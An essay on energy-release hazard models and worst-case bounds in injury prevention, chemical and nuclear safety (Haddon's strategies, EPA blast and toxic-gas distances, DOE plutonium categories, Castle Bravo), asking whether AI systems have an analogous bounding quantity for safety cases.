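# Energy-release hazard models and the search for a bounding quantity in AI systems

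## How energy explains injury and sets an upper limit on harm

An energy-release hazard model treats an accident as a transfer of energy. A failure releases the energy that a car, boiler or power line holds or carries, and people are harmed if it reaches them in an amount, or at a rate, that their bodies cannot withstand. Public health researchers developed this view of injury in the middle of the twentieth century. Engineers also use it to set a worst-case bound, an upper limit on harm that holds however the system fails. Because energy cannot be created, the energy inside a machine limits the damage the machine can do. The measurable thing that sets such a limit, in this case energy, is called a bounding quantity. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems have a bounding quantity matters in practice because nobody can list in advance all the ways such a system might fail.

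### The necessary agent of injury

*Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care* (Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues) recounts that many public health officials in the first half of the twentieth century thought injuries were random or unavoidable, and so outside the reach of science. The epidemiologist John E. Gordon challenged that view in 1949, pointing out that injuries occur in local outbreaks, rise and fall with the seasons, and differ between town and country, much as infectious diseases do. An infectious disease has an agent, the germ. Gordon looked for the equivalent in accidents and settled on objects, such as a glass-paneled door or a loose board in a house.

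In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), William Haddon Jr., a physician who became the first head of the US federal highway safety agency, explained why it was wrong to treat hazardous objects as the agents of injury. In epidemiology, an agent is something whose action is necessary for a particular kind of damage. But people fall where there are no loose boards and cut themselves where there are no glass doors. A list of hazardous objects can therefore grow forever, and studying them one by one will not show what the injuries have in common. Medicine had already made the same change with disease, as doctors replaced names that described symptoms, such as "infantile paralysis" and "three-day fever", with names for causes as they discovered them.

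In 1961, the psychologist James J. Gibson of Cornell University identified energy as the agent of injury. "Injuries to a living organism can be produced only by some energy interchange," he wrote, and the energy is mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. (Sleet and colleagues date the idea to 1959; 1961 is the year of the publication that Haddon cites.) Haddon reached essentially the same conclusion three months later. He had attended part of the conference for which Gibson wrote his paper, but had neither heard nor read it. Both saw that falls, car crashes and bullets all injure through mechanical energy, while burns are caused by heat and electrocutions by electric current. Haddon treated a few cases separately, including drowning and cyanide poisoning, in which the agent interferes with the body's own exchange of energy.

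A classification by forms of energy improves on Gordon's scheme because, as Gibson argued, it could be exhaustive. No list of objects such as boards and doors can cover every cause of injury. If every injury of some kind requires mechanical energy, then limiting that energy limits all injuries of that kind, including those caused in ways nobody has thought of.

### Vehicles, hosts and thresholds

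Haddon extended the comparison with infection to the carriers through which energy usually reaches a person, calling inanimate carriers vehicles and living ones vectors. A power line is a vehicle of electricity, and a hot rivet is a vehicle of heat. An animal that crushes or tears is a vector of mechanical energy. In Haddon's view, confusing the vehicle with the agent is like studying malaria without distinguishing the mosquito from the parasite. Many good safety measures do act on the vehicle, as insulation on a wire does, but explaining why they work requires distinguishing the vehicle from the energy it carries.

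The host is the person who may be harmed, and some hosts are more easily injured than others. A knock that most people would soon forget can seriously hurt someone with hemophilia. The injury threshold is the level of energy exchange at which damage begins, and it depends on the rate of the exchange as well as the amount. Haddon gives the example of an astronaut, whose body gains a huge amount of mechanical energy from the rocket and loses it all on the return to Earth. The astronaut is unhurt because both exchanges are slow enough to keep the forces below the threshold.

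A body of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*². If it comes to rest over a distance *d*, the average force on it is that energy divided by *d*, and its average deceleration is *v*²/(2*d*). Doubling the stopping distance therefore halves the average force for the same energy.

Hugh De Haven was the first to study injury in these terms. He had trained as a pilot in the First World War and was the only survivor of a midair collision in 1917. He suspected that such survivals had a physical reason, though according to Ramsey (2015), in *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)*, most people at the time put them down to luck. He collected newspaper reports of people who had lived through long falls, worked out the forces in eight cases, and in 1942 published a paper on falls from 50 to 150 feet (15 to 46 meters).

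A magazine summary from that year, which Weird Universe's *Longest fall without a parachute* (2021) reprints, describes a 42-year-old woman who fell 55 feet and hit well-packed garden soil at 37 miles per hour (60 km/h). She left a hollow four inches (10 cm) deep, got up and said she was not even hurt. By the formula above, her average deceleration was about 140 times that of gravity. The same summary puts the blow to the head of someone who slips and hits a concrete sidewalk at more than 300 times gravity. Nader's *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety* quotes a similar comparison that De Haven made later: a head that hits a surface at 50 miles per hour and dents it by five or six inches suffers less force than one that hits ice after a slip. That dent gives an average of roughly 170 to 200 times gravity, which supports his comparison.

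De Haven's claim was about what a body can withstand, and a few well-measured cases are good evidence for that, though eight survivors picked from newspapers cannot show how often people survive such falls. Some contemporaries called him a crackpot, as Guru Madhavan relates in a book extract on Scroll.in. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) describes a later, deliberate test in which the US Air Force officer John Paul Stapp, strapped into a rocket sled, went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury. His average deceleration was about 21 times gravity. Per kilogram of body weight, Stapp lost nearly 300 times as much energy as the woman in the garden, at around 15 percent of her deceleration.

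The amount of energy does not predict the injury, because a large amount may do nothing if it leaves the body slowly or spreads over a wide area. But a small amount can do only limited damage, even in the worst case, and this is enough to set an upper limit on harm.

### Haddon's ten strategies

From this account of injury Haddon derived a list of ways to reduce it. The best-known version appeared in 1970 in a short paper called "On the Escape of Tigers", and dealt with energy alone. By 1980 Haddon had reworked the list to cover hazards of every kind, including poisons and germs. In that later form the ten strategies, in order, are:

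1. Do not create the hazard at all (produce no plutonium).
2. Create less of it (lower the speed of vehicles, put less lead in paint).
3. Prevent its release (bolt the roof of a mine).
4. Change the rate of release or its distribution in space (brakes, shutoff valves, the control rods of a reactor).
5. Keep the hazard and the people apart in time or space (evacuation, walkways over roads).
6. Put a material barrier between them (surgical gloves, containment buildings).
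7. Change the relevant qualities of the hazard (roadside poles that break away when a car hits them).
8. Make people or structures more resistant (vaccination, earthquake-resistant buildings).
9. Begin to counter damage that has already occurred (rescue the shipwrecked).
10. Repair and rehabilitate (surgery, rebuilding after a fire).

The strategies are in the order of an accident, from the existence of the hazard to the recovery of the victim. Only strategies 1 and 2 change how much energy there is to release. A bolted mine roof can still give way and a containment building can crack, so someone who relies on either has to argue that it will hold, but nobody has to make that argument about plutonium that was never produced.

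Almost nothing on Haddon's list depends on knowing why accidents start, which he considered one of its merits. Pasteurization makes milk safe even if nobody knows which germs were in it. People who leave the area around a burning chemical plant escape the fumes whether or not anyone knows what the fumes contain. Baker and Haddon make the same argument for airbags and guardrails, which save lives whether a crash begins with a drunk or suicidal driver, a burst tire or an icy road. They contrast these devices with attempts to change behavior. When researchers tested a television campaign for seat belts in a town with two cable systems, viewers who saw the messages wore their belts no more often than before.

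Car makers long resisted this reasoning, arguing that drivers should not crash in the first place. In a late-1960s paper, *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, Haddon answered with an estimate that at least one American car in five would at some time be in a crash that injured someone by throwing them against its interior. Designers should therefore assume that a crash will happen and consider its effects on the people inside. Sleet and colleagues cite an estimate that the federal vehicle standards that grew out of Haddon's approach saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002.

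### The limit that conservation of energy sets

Haddon's strategies reduce harm without a full account of its causes. Conservation of energy adds a number. Draw an imaginary boundary around a machine and whatever could react with it. Let *E*₀ be the energy inside at the start, *E*in the energy that enters during the accident, and *E*out the energy that leaves. Energy is neither created nor destroyed, so what remains inside at the end is

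*E*₀ + *E*in − *E*out.

If *E*₀ counts all the energy that the contents could possibly give up, this remainder cannot fall below zero. Therefore

*E*out ≤ *E*₀ + *E*in.

The energy released cannot exceed the energy stored plus the energy supplied. Engineers call the total energy or dangerous material inside the boundary the inventory.

Suppose an analyst can state, for any amount of energy, the most harm it could do if it reached people in the worst possible way. This maximum never falls as the energy rises, so the harm from the accident cannot exceed the maximum for *E*₀ + *E*in. The bound does not depend on whether a valve was faulty, an operator was careless or events happened in a particular order. An analyst who works from a list of possible failures may omit the worst one. Such an omission does not affect a worst-case bound, which depends instead on whether the inventory is complete.

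*35 m Vertical Free Fall* (2014), a medical case report, describes a patient who fell 35 meters, about thirteen stories, for unknown reasons and went through the roof of a toilet container. From the height and the patient's weight, the report calculates a speed of 26.2 meters per second at impact and a kinetic energy of 24,007 joules. Anyone could have calculated that energy before the fall, without knowing why the fall would happen. The patient survived, but that depended heavily on the roof, a thin steel sheet over foam and chipboard, which gave way and absorbed part of the energy.

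The same calculation works for a car. One with a mass of 1,500 kg, traveling at 50 km/h (13.9 meters per second), has a kinetic energy of

½ × 1,500 × 13.9² ≈ 145,000 joules, or 145 kJ.

At 100 km/h the car has four times the energy of motion it has at 50 km/h, about 579 kJ. A collision with a wall can release at most that much energy of motion, whether the driver fell asleep or the brakes failed. A device that limits the car to 50 km/h cuts that maximum by three quarters, and the engineer who fits it doesn't need to know anything about the driver.

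The 145 kJ figure depends on which objects and which forms of energy the analyst counts. A tank with 40 liters of gasoline holds around 1.3 million kJ of chemical energy, nearly nine thousand times as much, so 145 kJ is an upper limit for the impact but not for a fire. If the car hits an oncoming truck, the truck's energy counts too.

### AI systems and the terms that describe them

The AI systems considered here are built around a model, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Developers set those numbers by training. A computer runs through the training data, a huge collection of text and other examples, and adjusts the numbers step by step so that the model predicts the data better. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute. Running the finished model is called inference, and the number of operations that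 takes is the inference compute.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including the user's request, any accompanying documents and the model's own output so far. By itself, a model only turns tokens into more tokens. It can affect other things once somebody connects it to tools, which are programs, accounts, websites or machines that it is allowed to operate. An agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. For example, an agent that handles a company's invoices might open an email, look up the supplier, order a payment and check that the payment went through.

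A model's capability is what it can do when a competent user tries to get it to do something. Much of that capability comes from generalization, which means competent or patterned behavior on inputs that were not in the training data. Models would be of little use without generalization, but it also means that a developer who knows exactly what a model was trained on still does not know everything the model may do.

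Someone still has to vouch for AI systems before people rely on them. In hazardous industries, this usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a pressure vessel, an engineer can calculate the stored energy from the pressure and volume, then work out how far away people must stand. An engineer writing a safety case for an AI agent has mostly test results, which can cover only a tiny share of the inputs the agent may receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different inputs just ten tokens long. Each new kind of failure that testers find may force the engineer to revise the argument, and the next kind may be worse. A bounding quantity would make this open-ended search unnecessary, because its limit would cover failures that no test had found. Developers can already measure or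 restrict several candidates, including compute, context length, training data and access to tools. For any of these to limit a harm as energy does in a car crash, the harm would have to be impossible without it, and a known amount of it would have to imply a known limit on the harm.

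## Calculating the worst case from stored energy or material

An engineer follows much the same procedure to set a worst-case bound for a propane tank, a pressure vessel or a store of plutonium:

1. Draw a boundary around the equipment and whatever could react with its contents.
2. List the energy and dangerous material inside, the people and objects they could harm, and the barriers in between.
3. Take the largest quantity that could be present, even if the usual quantity is smaller.
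4. Assume that all of it escapes.
5. Convert the quantity into a consequence, such as the distance a blast reaches or the radiation dose to a bystander.
6. Decide which barriers to credit, meaning which ones the calculation may rely on to reduce the result.

A barrier is anything that keeps energy or dangerous material away from what it could harm. An engineer who assumes that every barrier fails may calculate a worst case too large to be useful, but each barrier assumed to work adds a claim that somebody has to defend.

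### Listing the sources, targets and barriers

Energy trace and barrier analysis is a method for making the list that applies Gibson's and Haddon's account of injury. The analyst takes each form of energy in turn, traces it from its source to whatever it could reach, and notes any barriers in between. The System Safety Development Center's *Barrier analysis*, a report for the US nuclear program, reduces the task to three things: the energy, the target (a person or an object of value), and the barriers and controls that keep the two apart.

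The method is part of a larger system, the Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT). W. G. Johnson, a retired general manager of the National Safety Council, developed it in the early 1970s for what later became the US Department of Energy. *MORT User's Manual* (Knox and Eicher, 1992) defines an accident as an unwanted transfer of energy that injures people or damages property because barriers were missing or inadequate. It calls a barrier failure that does no harm an incident. It advises the analyst to trace the energy and then examine the possible barriers one at a time, including those that block the energy and those that keep people away from it. The analyst also asks whether the energy had a function in the system, because removing energy that has no function sacrifices nothing.

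The complete MORT chart has more than 1,500 items, on subjects from first aid to management policy. The list of energy sources at a site is usually far shorter, because energy comes in only a few forms. At a depot where a road tanker delivers propane, the list would include the chemical energy of the propane, the pressure in the storage tank, the electricity that runs the pumps and the motion of the tanker. The targets include the driver, the neighbors and the storage tank, which the tanker could back into. The barriers include the posts in front of the tank, its steel wall and the empty ground between the depot and the nearest houses.

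A 20,000 kg tanker at 10 km/h has about 77 kJ of kinetic energy, whereas 10,000 pounds (4,500 kg) of propane releases around 210 million kJ when it burns. A collision with the storage tank would be only a trigger, a small cause that releases a large amount of energy stored elsewhere. An analyst who followed the tanker's energy only as far as the storage tank would leave out nearly all the energy in the accident. Listing the propane as an energy source makes the worst case cover the collision, even if the analyst never thought of it.

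### A tank of propane or toxic gas

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires companies that hold large amounts of any of 77 toxic or 63 flammable substances to estimate how far an accident could reach. In EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999), a guide for chemical distributors, the worst case is the release of the largest quantity in any single vessel or pipe. The company does not have to find a possible cause for the release, and it may not argue that the release is unlikely.

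For a flammable substance, the worst case is an explosion of the escaped vapor. EPA offers a simple formula, which compares the fuel with the explosive TNT:

*D* = 0.0037 × (*Q* × *H*/*H*TNT)^(1/3)

Here *Q* is the mass of fuel in pounds, *H* is the heat released by burning a given mass of the fuel, and *H*TNT is the same figure for TNT. *D* is the distance in miles at which the blast has weakened to 1 pound per square inch (psi) above normal air pressure. EPA does not consider serious injuries likely beyond roughly that distance.

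Propane gives off about ten times as much heat as the same mass of TNT. EPA also assumes that only 10 percent of the fuel takes part in the explosion, and has built that assumption into the constant 0.0037. The two factors nearly cancel, so a pound of propane counts as about a pound of TNT. (The 10 percent is a convention; if all the fuel exploded, the distance would be a little more than twice as great.) For propane the formula simplifies to *D* = 0.0080 × *Q*^(1/3), and for 10,000 pounds it gives

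*D* = 0.0080 × 21.5 ≈ 0.17 mile, or about 275 meters.

A tank with eight times as much propane, 80,000 pounds, has a worst-case distance of 0.34 mile, which is only twice as far. This is because the blast spreads in every direction, so it fills eight times the volume when it travels twice as far. EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) has a table of distances for quantities from 500 to 2,000,000 pounds. Over that 4,000-fold range, the formula gives distances for propane from 0.06 mile to 1 mile. A company can therefore get a good estimate of the distance from a rough measurement of its propane. However, halving the contents of the tank shortens the distance by only about a fifth.

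Toxic gases do their damage without an explosion, so EPA uses the mass of the gas and leaves energy out. The company assumes that the whole contents of the vessel escape at ground level over ten minutes, into a light wind and very stable air, which dilute the gas slowly. The distance ends where nearly everyone could breathe the air for up to an hour without serious or irreversible harm. The formula is

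*D* = *A* × *R*^*B*

where *R* is the release rate in pounds per minute, and *A* and *B* are constants for the particular gas and terrain. A vessel with 20,000 pounds of sulfur dioxide releases 2,000 pounds a minute. In open country the distance is

*D* = 0.165 × 2,000^0.5562 ≈ 11 miles.

The distance is 4.5 miles among buildings or trees, which stir the air and dilute the cloud faster. The same mass of propane has a worst-case distance of 0.22 mile. Phosgene is far more poisonous than sulfur dioxide, and by EPA's constants just 2,000 pounds of it could reach about 19 miles in open country. A limit on the total mass of chemicals at a site would therefore be a very poor guide to the possible harm. Each substance needs its own limit, based on its own conversion from quantity to distance.

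In calculating the worst case, the company may count passive barriers, which work without anything having to operate. These include a dike, which is a low wall that contains a spill, and a building that would survive whatever broke the vessel. EPA does not let the company count active barriers, such as automatic shutoff valves, relief valves and water sprays, because they have to operate at the right moment.

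A passive barrier, such as a dike, may not reduce the worst-case distance much. If 10,000 pounds of cyclohexylamine, a toxic liquid, spilled on open ground, the pool would cover 5,600 square feet and give off about 20 pounds of vapor a minute. A dike that confined the pool to 4,000 square feet would cut this to 14 pounds a minute. At a rural site, the worst-case distance would fall from 0.7 to 0.6 mile.

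EPA also requires a second calculation, for an accident more likely than the worst case. In this one, the company may count active barriers and assume more typical weather and a smaller leak. For sulfur dioxide in open country, the hazard distance is 0.6 mile for a leak of 160 pounds a minute, compared with 11 miles for the sudden loss of 20,000 pounds.

Some parts of EPA's worst case are less strict than its treatment of valves. If company procedures limit how full a vessel may be, the company may use that limit as the largest quantity. Procedures should set such a limit for liquid ammonia, which expands a great deal when it warms. The company may also ignore pipes and vessels connected to the largest one, although EPA acknowledges that a larger release is sometimes conceivable. One purpose of the definition is to give every site a common basis for comparison, which is a more modest aim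 than setting a strict upper limit.

### A pressure vessel full of air or water

A manufacturer tests a new pressure vessel by filling it with air or water and raising the pressure above its operating level. The walls have to withstand the same pressure either way, but the stored energy is very different.

When a vessel of compressed air bursts, the air expands until it reaches atmospheric pressure, and does work as it expands. If the expansion is too fast for heat to flow in from outside, that work is

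*E* = *p*₁*V*/(γ − 1) × [1 − (*p*₀/*p*₁)^((γ − 1)/γ)]

where *V* is the volume of the vessel, *p*₁ is the pressure inside, *p*₀ is atmospheric pressure, and γ is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air. Both pressures are absolute, meaning that they count from a vacuum. A gauge shows pressure above atmospheric, so a reading of 10 bar means an absolute pressure of about 11 bar, or 1.1 million pascals. For a vessel of one cubic meter,

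*E* = 1,100,000 × 1/0.4 × [1 − (1/11)^0.286] ≈ 1.4 million joules (1.4 MJ).

That is the energy in about 0.3 kg of TNT, or the kinetic energy of a 1,500 kg car at a little over 150 km/h. A simpler formula, (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*V*/(γ − 1), gives 2.5 MJ for the same vessel. This is the heat needed to raise the air in a sealed container from atmospheric pressure to 11 bar, and an engineer who wants to be more cautious can use this larger figure.

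Water hardly compresses, so it stores very little energy under pressure. The formula is

*E* = *p*²*V*/(2*K*)

where *p* is the gauge pressure and *K*, about 2.2 billion pascals for water, measures how strongly the liquid resists compression. At 10 bar, a cubic meter of water stores

*E* = 1,000,000² × 1/(2 × 2,200,000,000) ≈ 230 joules.

The pressurized water stores about as much energy as a 10 kg weight gains in a fall of 2.3 meters, or about one six-thousandth of the energy in the air. If the vessel cracks, the water loses its pressure once about half a liter has leaked out, whereas the air would have to expand to several times its original volume to lose its pressure.

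For this reason engineers prefer to test vessels with water, which stresses the welds just as much. Switching from air to water is an example of Haddon's second strategy, creating less of the hazard. Engineers still use air or another gas in some cases, such as when a vessel could not support the water's weight, and then rely more on distance and shields.

The 230-joule limit covers only the energy of compression, so an engineer who considered only the pressure would miss other sources of energy. A cubic meter of water weighs 1,000 kg, and if the vessel stands two meters above the floor, the water has nearly 20,000 joules of gravitational energy. The stretched steel walls also store some energy. If the water is hotter than its normal boiling point, part of it flashes into steam when the pressure drops.

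An engineer can also convert the 1.4 MJ of the air test into a distance. If all of the energy goes into the blast, instead of a tenth, EPA's relation puts the 1 psi limit about 11 meters away. Pieces of the vessel may fly much farther, so the engineer has to calculate their range separately. The same 1.4 MJ is an upper limit on the kinetic energy that the expanding air can give to all the pieces together. The same stored energy can therefore give very different distances, depending on whether it reaches people as a blast or as flying pieces.

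### A building that holds plutonium

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns laboratories and weapons plants that handle radioactive material. In a safety standard, DOE (2018) sorts these facilities into three hazard categories, mainly by how much of this material they hold. An accident at a Category 1 facility, such as a research reactor of 20 megawatts or more, could seriously affect people off site. An accident at a Category 2 facility could seriously affect people elsewhere on the site, and one at a Category 3 facility only people close by. Facilities with smaller amounts do not have to meet the safety-analysis rules that apply to the three categories.

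The thresholds come from a dose calculation. Radiation dose is measured in rem, and people in the United States receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. A facility reaches Category 2 if it holds enough material to give 1 rem to someone just under 300 meters away, under DOE's standard assumptions about the release. It reaches Category 3 if it holds enough to give 10 rem to someone 30 meters away.

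For plutonium-239, the Category 2 threshold is 1,090 grams. DOE assumes that one thousandth of this, 1.09 grams, gets into the air in a form that people can inhale. The wind dilutes it, and a person doing light work downwind breathes in about one part in 30 million of what escaped. That is 36 billionths of a gram, enough for a dose of 1 rem. The Category 3 threshold for plutonium-239 is 38.2 grams.

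A building usually holds several radioactive substances. The operator divides the amount of each by its own threshold and adds up the results, and the building reaches the category if the sum is 1 or more. With 20 grams of plutonium-239 and 0.5 grams of americium-241, whose Category 3 threshold is 0.835 grams, the sum is

20/38.2 + 0.5/0.835 ≈ 0.52 + 0.60 = 1.12.

The building is therefore in Category 3, although neither substance alone would put it there. If the amounts vary over time, the operator has to use the maximum. This first sorting requires no accident scenario, and the training-compute thresholds in some AI rules are attractive for the same reason.

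A separate limit applies to materials that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. An accidental chain reaction produces radiation and new radioactive substances, so the dose calculation for the original plutonium no longer covers the harm. A facility with more than 450 grams of plutonium-239 goes into Category 2 unless the operator can show that a chain reaction is impossible there. The operator can rely on limits on what may enter the building to show this, but not on valves, alarms or procedures inside it.

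Operators can leave some material out of the sum. DOE allows them to count buildings separately if a fire or other accident in one cannot involve the material in another. They may also exclude radioactive sources in sealed capsules that have passed heat and impact tests, and material in certified shipping containers that stay closed. The total therefore depends on these barriers holding, and DOE requires further analysis if an accident at the site could be more severe than the capsule or container can survive.

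When an operator needs a closer estimate, the usual measure is the source term, the amount of radioactive material that escapes into the air in a form that people can breathe in. It is the product of five factors:

source term = MAR × DR × ARF × RF × LPF

A handbook from DOE defines them:

- The material at risk (MAR) is the amount that the accident could act on.
- The damage ratio (DR) is the fraction of it that the accident actually affects.
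- The airborne release fraction (ARF) is the fraction of the affected material that gets into the air.
- The respirable fraction (RF) is the fraction of the airborne material in particles small enough to inhale, usually 10 micrometers across or less.
- The leak path factor (LPF) is the fraction that gets past walls and filters to the outside.

Suppose that a room contains 1,000 grams of plutonium-239 powder and an accident spills half of it. Let 0.2 percent of the spilled powder become airborne, with 30 percent of that in particles small enough to inhale, and let the filters stop all but a thousandth. These are round figures for illustration. The source term is

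1,000 × 0.5 × 0.002 × 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003 grams.

The table shows how this result depends on the analyst's assumptions. The doses use the same assumptions about wind and breathing as the Category 2 threshold.

| What the analyst assumes | Source term | Dose just under 300 meters away |
|---|---|---|
| All the powder escapes and people can inhale all of it | 1,000 g | about 920 rem |
| Only 0.2 percent becomes airborne, and 30 percent of that is small enough to inhale | 0.6 g | 0.55 rem |
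| In addition, half of the powder does not spill | 0.3 g | 0.28 rem |
| In addition, the filters work | 0.0003 g | 0.0003 rem |

An analyst can calculate the source term in the first row just by weighing the material. It is more than three million times the source term in the last row, and the whole difference comes from claims about powder, accidents or filters. Some of these claims have good evidence. DOE's handbook compiles experiments in which researchers spilled, burned and blew apart samples of plutonium, uranium and similar materials, and gives a typical and a cautious value for many kinds of accident. Louie's *Computational Capability to Substantiate DOE-HDBK-3010 Data* reports that analysts at DOE sites tend to use the cautious values. But the fraction that becomes airborne differs between a spill, a fire and an explosion, so an analyst who uses it has to know what kinds of accident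 are possible, which brings back some of the need to predict failures.

DOE requires the analysis to include a version of each accident in which none of the preventive or protective controls work. The analyst may not dismiss an accident merely because its probability is below one in a million per year. The analyst may leave out an accident in the facility's operations only if physical laws make it impossible or if it would take a long series of unlikely human errors that nobody would have a reason to make. Analysts have to consider a wide range of reasons, but not a deliberate wish to cause harm, so the human-error test does not cover sabotage.

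The thresholds also rely on release fractions. DOE uses 1.0 for gases, 0.5 for substances that burn or evaporate very easily, 0.01 for moderately volatile ones such as cesium, and 0.001 for other solids, powders and liquids. DOE acknowledges that some accidents with powders and liquids release a much larger fraction, but considers such an accident unlikely to affect all the material in a building. The 0.001 figure is a cautious average, so the thresholds are less strict than the first row of the table.

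The form of the material can matter as much as the amount. Phosphorus-32 has a Category 3 threshold of about 12 curies (a unit of radioactivity) because DOE treats it as a material that burns easily and assigns it a release fraction of 0.5. For phosphorus-32 dissolved in water, DOE suggests that a release fraction of 0.01 may be appropriate, which would raise the threshold to 600 curies.

### When the inventory is a material

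DOE's calculation for plutonium and EPA's for toxic gases both start from an amount of material. A fire or an explosion may carry the plutonium into the air, but the amount of energy does not limit the harm. A few grams of plutonium dust can injure someone even if hardly any energy goes into spreading it.

Material can serve as a bounding quantity because it is also conserved. Chemical reactions rearrange atoms without creating or destroying them, so the inequality for energy also holds for the plutonium in a building.

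However, chemical reactions conserve atoms, not the compounds they form. A warehouse that stores sulfur but no sulfur dioxide can still release a cloud of sulfur dioxide if it catches fire. The analyst can calculate the upper limit from the amount of sulfur. Each sulfur atom combines with two oxygen atoms, each with almost exactly half its mass, so 1,000 kg of sulfur can produce at most about 2,000 kg of sulfur dioxide, however the fire starts.

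## Checking whether a worst-case limit is sound

A real accident can exceed a worst-case limit even when the arithmetic behind the limit is correct. The quantity may have little to do with the harm, the count may leave something out, or the conversion from quantity to harm may be wrong. Physical cases of each mistake lead to five conditions that a bounding quantity must meet. The conditions are not specific to energy or plutonium, so an analyst can also apply them to quantities such as the number of tokens an AI system reads.

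### Necessity: the harm cannot occur without the quantity

A limit on energy prevents only harms that need energy. Drowning and cyanide poisoning, which Haddon treated separately, need very little energy from outside the body. Frostbite fits even less well because it is caused by a lack of heat. Haddon compared it to scurvy and other deficiency diseases, and proposed calling the missing heat a "negative agent".

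The reasoning behind a worst-case bound assumes that less energy can never mean more harm. That assumption does not hold for frostbite, because putting an upper limit on the heat in a cold store would make frostbite more likely.

One remedy is to define injury more broadly. The Ghanaian injury registry described in *Head Injury Prevalence in a Population of Injured Patients Seeking Care* counts physical damage from sudden exposure to too much energy, but also impairment from a lack of air, water or heat, as in strangulation, drowning or freezing. *Developing a Fundamental Theoretical Definition for Athletic Injury*, by contrast, argues that without a transfer of energy there is, by definition, no injury. That works well for torn ligaments, but leaving a harm out of the definition does not prevent it, as when a diver runs out of air and dies.

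An engineer has to name the harm before choosing which quantity to limit. A limit on energy can limit burns and crushed bones, but suffocation needs a separate limit, a minimum amount of oxygen.

### Closure: no uncounted amount can appear

The inequality for energy works because a machine cannot make energy, but many other dangerous things can increase inside the boundary. One example is tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen used as fuel for nuclear fusion. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) describes how neutrons turn lithium into tritium. Slow neutrons do this to lithium-6, the rarer of the two stable forms, and fast neutrons do it to lithium-7 as well. A fusion reactor could use this reaction to breed its own fuel, so an inspector who weighed the tritium on the first day would learn little about how much the reactor might hold a year later.

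The inspector could weigh the lithium instead. Each lithium nucleus produces at most one tritium nucleus, which has half the mass of a lithium-6 nucleus, so 10 kg of lithium-6 can produce at most 5 kg of tritium. Counting sulfur to limit sulfur dioxide works the same way. Both methods require an ingredient that the process does not make.

The number of bacteria at the start does not limit how many there can be later. A single bacterium that divides every 20 minutes has about 17 million descendants after eight hours. An upper limit has to be based on something the bacteria cannot make for themselves, such as the nutrients in the dish.

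A dangerous quantity can also enter a system from outside. An electric heater stores almost no energy when it is off, but at 13 amps on a 230-volt supply it draws about 3 kilowatts. In an hour it draws 10.8 MJ, more than seven times the energy in the cubic meter of compressed air considered earlier. The heater's energy limit depends on limits to both the current and how long it flows, and someone has to make sure that both hold.

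### Complete inventory: the count includes everything that could contribute

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), but the actual yield was 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles (18,000 square kilometers) and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the pretest estimate as 4 to 8 megatons, so the yield was almost double the top of that range.

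The usual explanation is that the designers left part of the fuel out of their calculations. Only 37 to 40 percent of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which they supposedly expected to be inert but which produced extra tritium and therefore more fusion. This explanation appears in popular histories and internal Los Alamos documents, and if true, it would be an ideal example of an incomplete inventory.

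Bates and Chadwick of Los Alamos report that it is false. Calculations with the laboratory's modern computer codes show that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. Colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, the other main US weapons design laboratory, checked this independently at their request and got similar results. The methods of the early 1950s treated lithium-7 very crudely, but this did not cause the factor-of-two error. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw, perhaps in the description of how materials behave under extreme pressure, and say that the real reason may never be known.

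The corrected history makes a stronger case for a complete inventory. If lithium-7 had been to blame, a designer might conclude that adding one item to the list would have been enough. But after seventy years, experts with far better computers still cannot say what the prediction missed, so only a limit that did not depend on predicting the reactions would have covered it.

A crude limit of this kind is easy to calculate. The device weighed 23,500 pounds, or about 10,660 kg. Its main fusion fuel, lithium-6 deuteride (a compound of lithium-6 and heavy hydrogen), releases about 64 kilotons per kilogram if all of it fuses, which is more than a kilogram of uranium gives by fission. If the entire device had consisted of that fuel, the yield would have been

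10,660 × 64 ≈ 680,000 kilotons, or 680 megatons.

This limit is about 45 times the actual yield and would have been little help in deciding where to station the ships. The 6-megaton figure was more useful because it relied on a prediction of how much fuel would react, but that also meant it could be wrong.

Anyone who leaves material out of the inventory therefore needs evidence that it cannot contribute to the accident. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for DOE-STD-3009-2014* (2026) applies this principle to material in sealed capsules and shipping containers. Operators may ignore this material when they assign a building a hazard category, but to leave it out of the accident analysis they must show that the containers would survive the accident in question.

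### Measurability: someone can know the amount before the event

A bounding quantity must be something people can measure, or at least limit, in advance, such as the speed of a car or the contents of a propane tank. The energy that a victim's body absorbs in a crash may explain the injuries very well, but nobody can measure it until the crash has happened.

Scientific knowledge of a quantity can also change quickly. A nucleus's cross section, measured in barns, describes how readily it reacts with a passing neutron. On the day of the Castle Bravo test in March 1954, a journal published an estimate of 0.05 barns for one way in which fast neutrons make tritium from lithium-7. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate of 0.325 ± 0.075 barns for tritium production, which was higher partly because it counted more kinds of reaction. The July estimate relied mostly on existing measurements and is close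 to the modern figure. Although lithium-7 did not cause the surprise at Bikini, a limit that used the March figure would have been out of date within four months.

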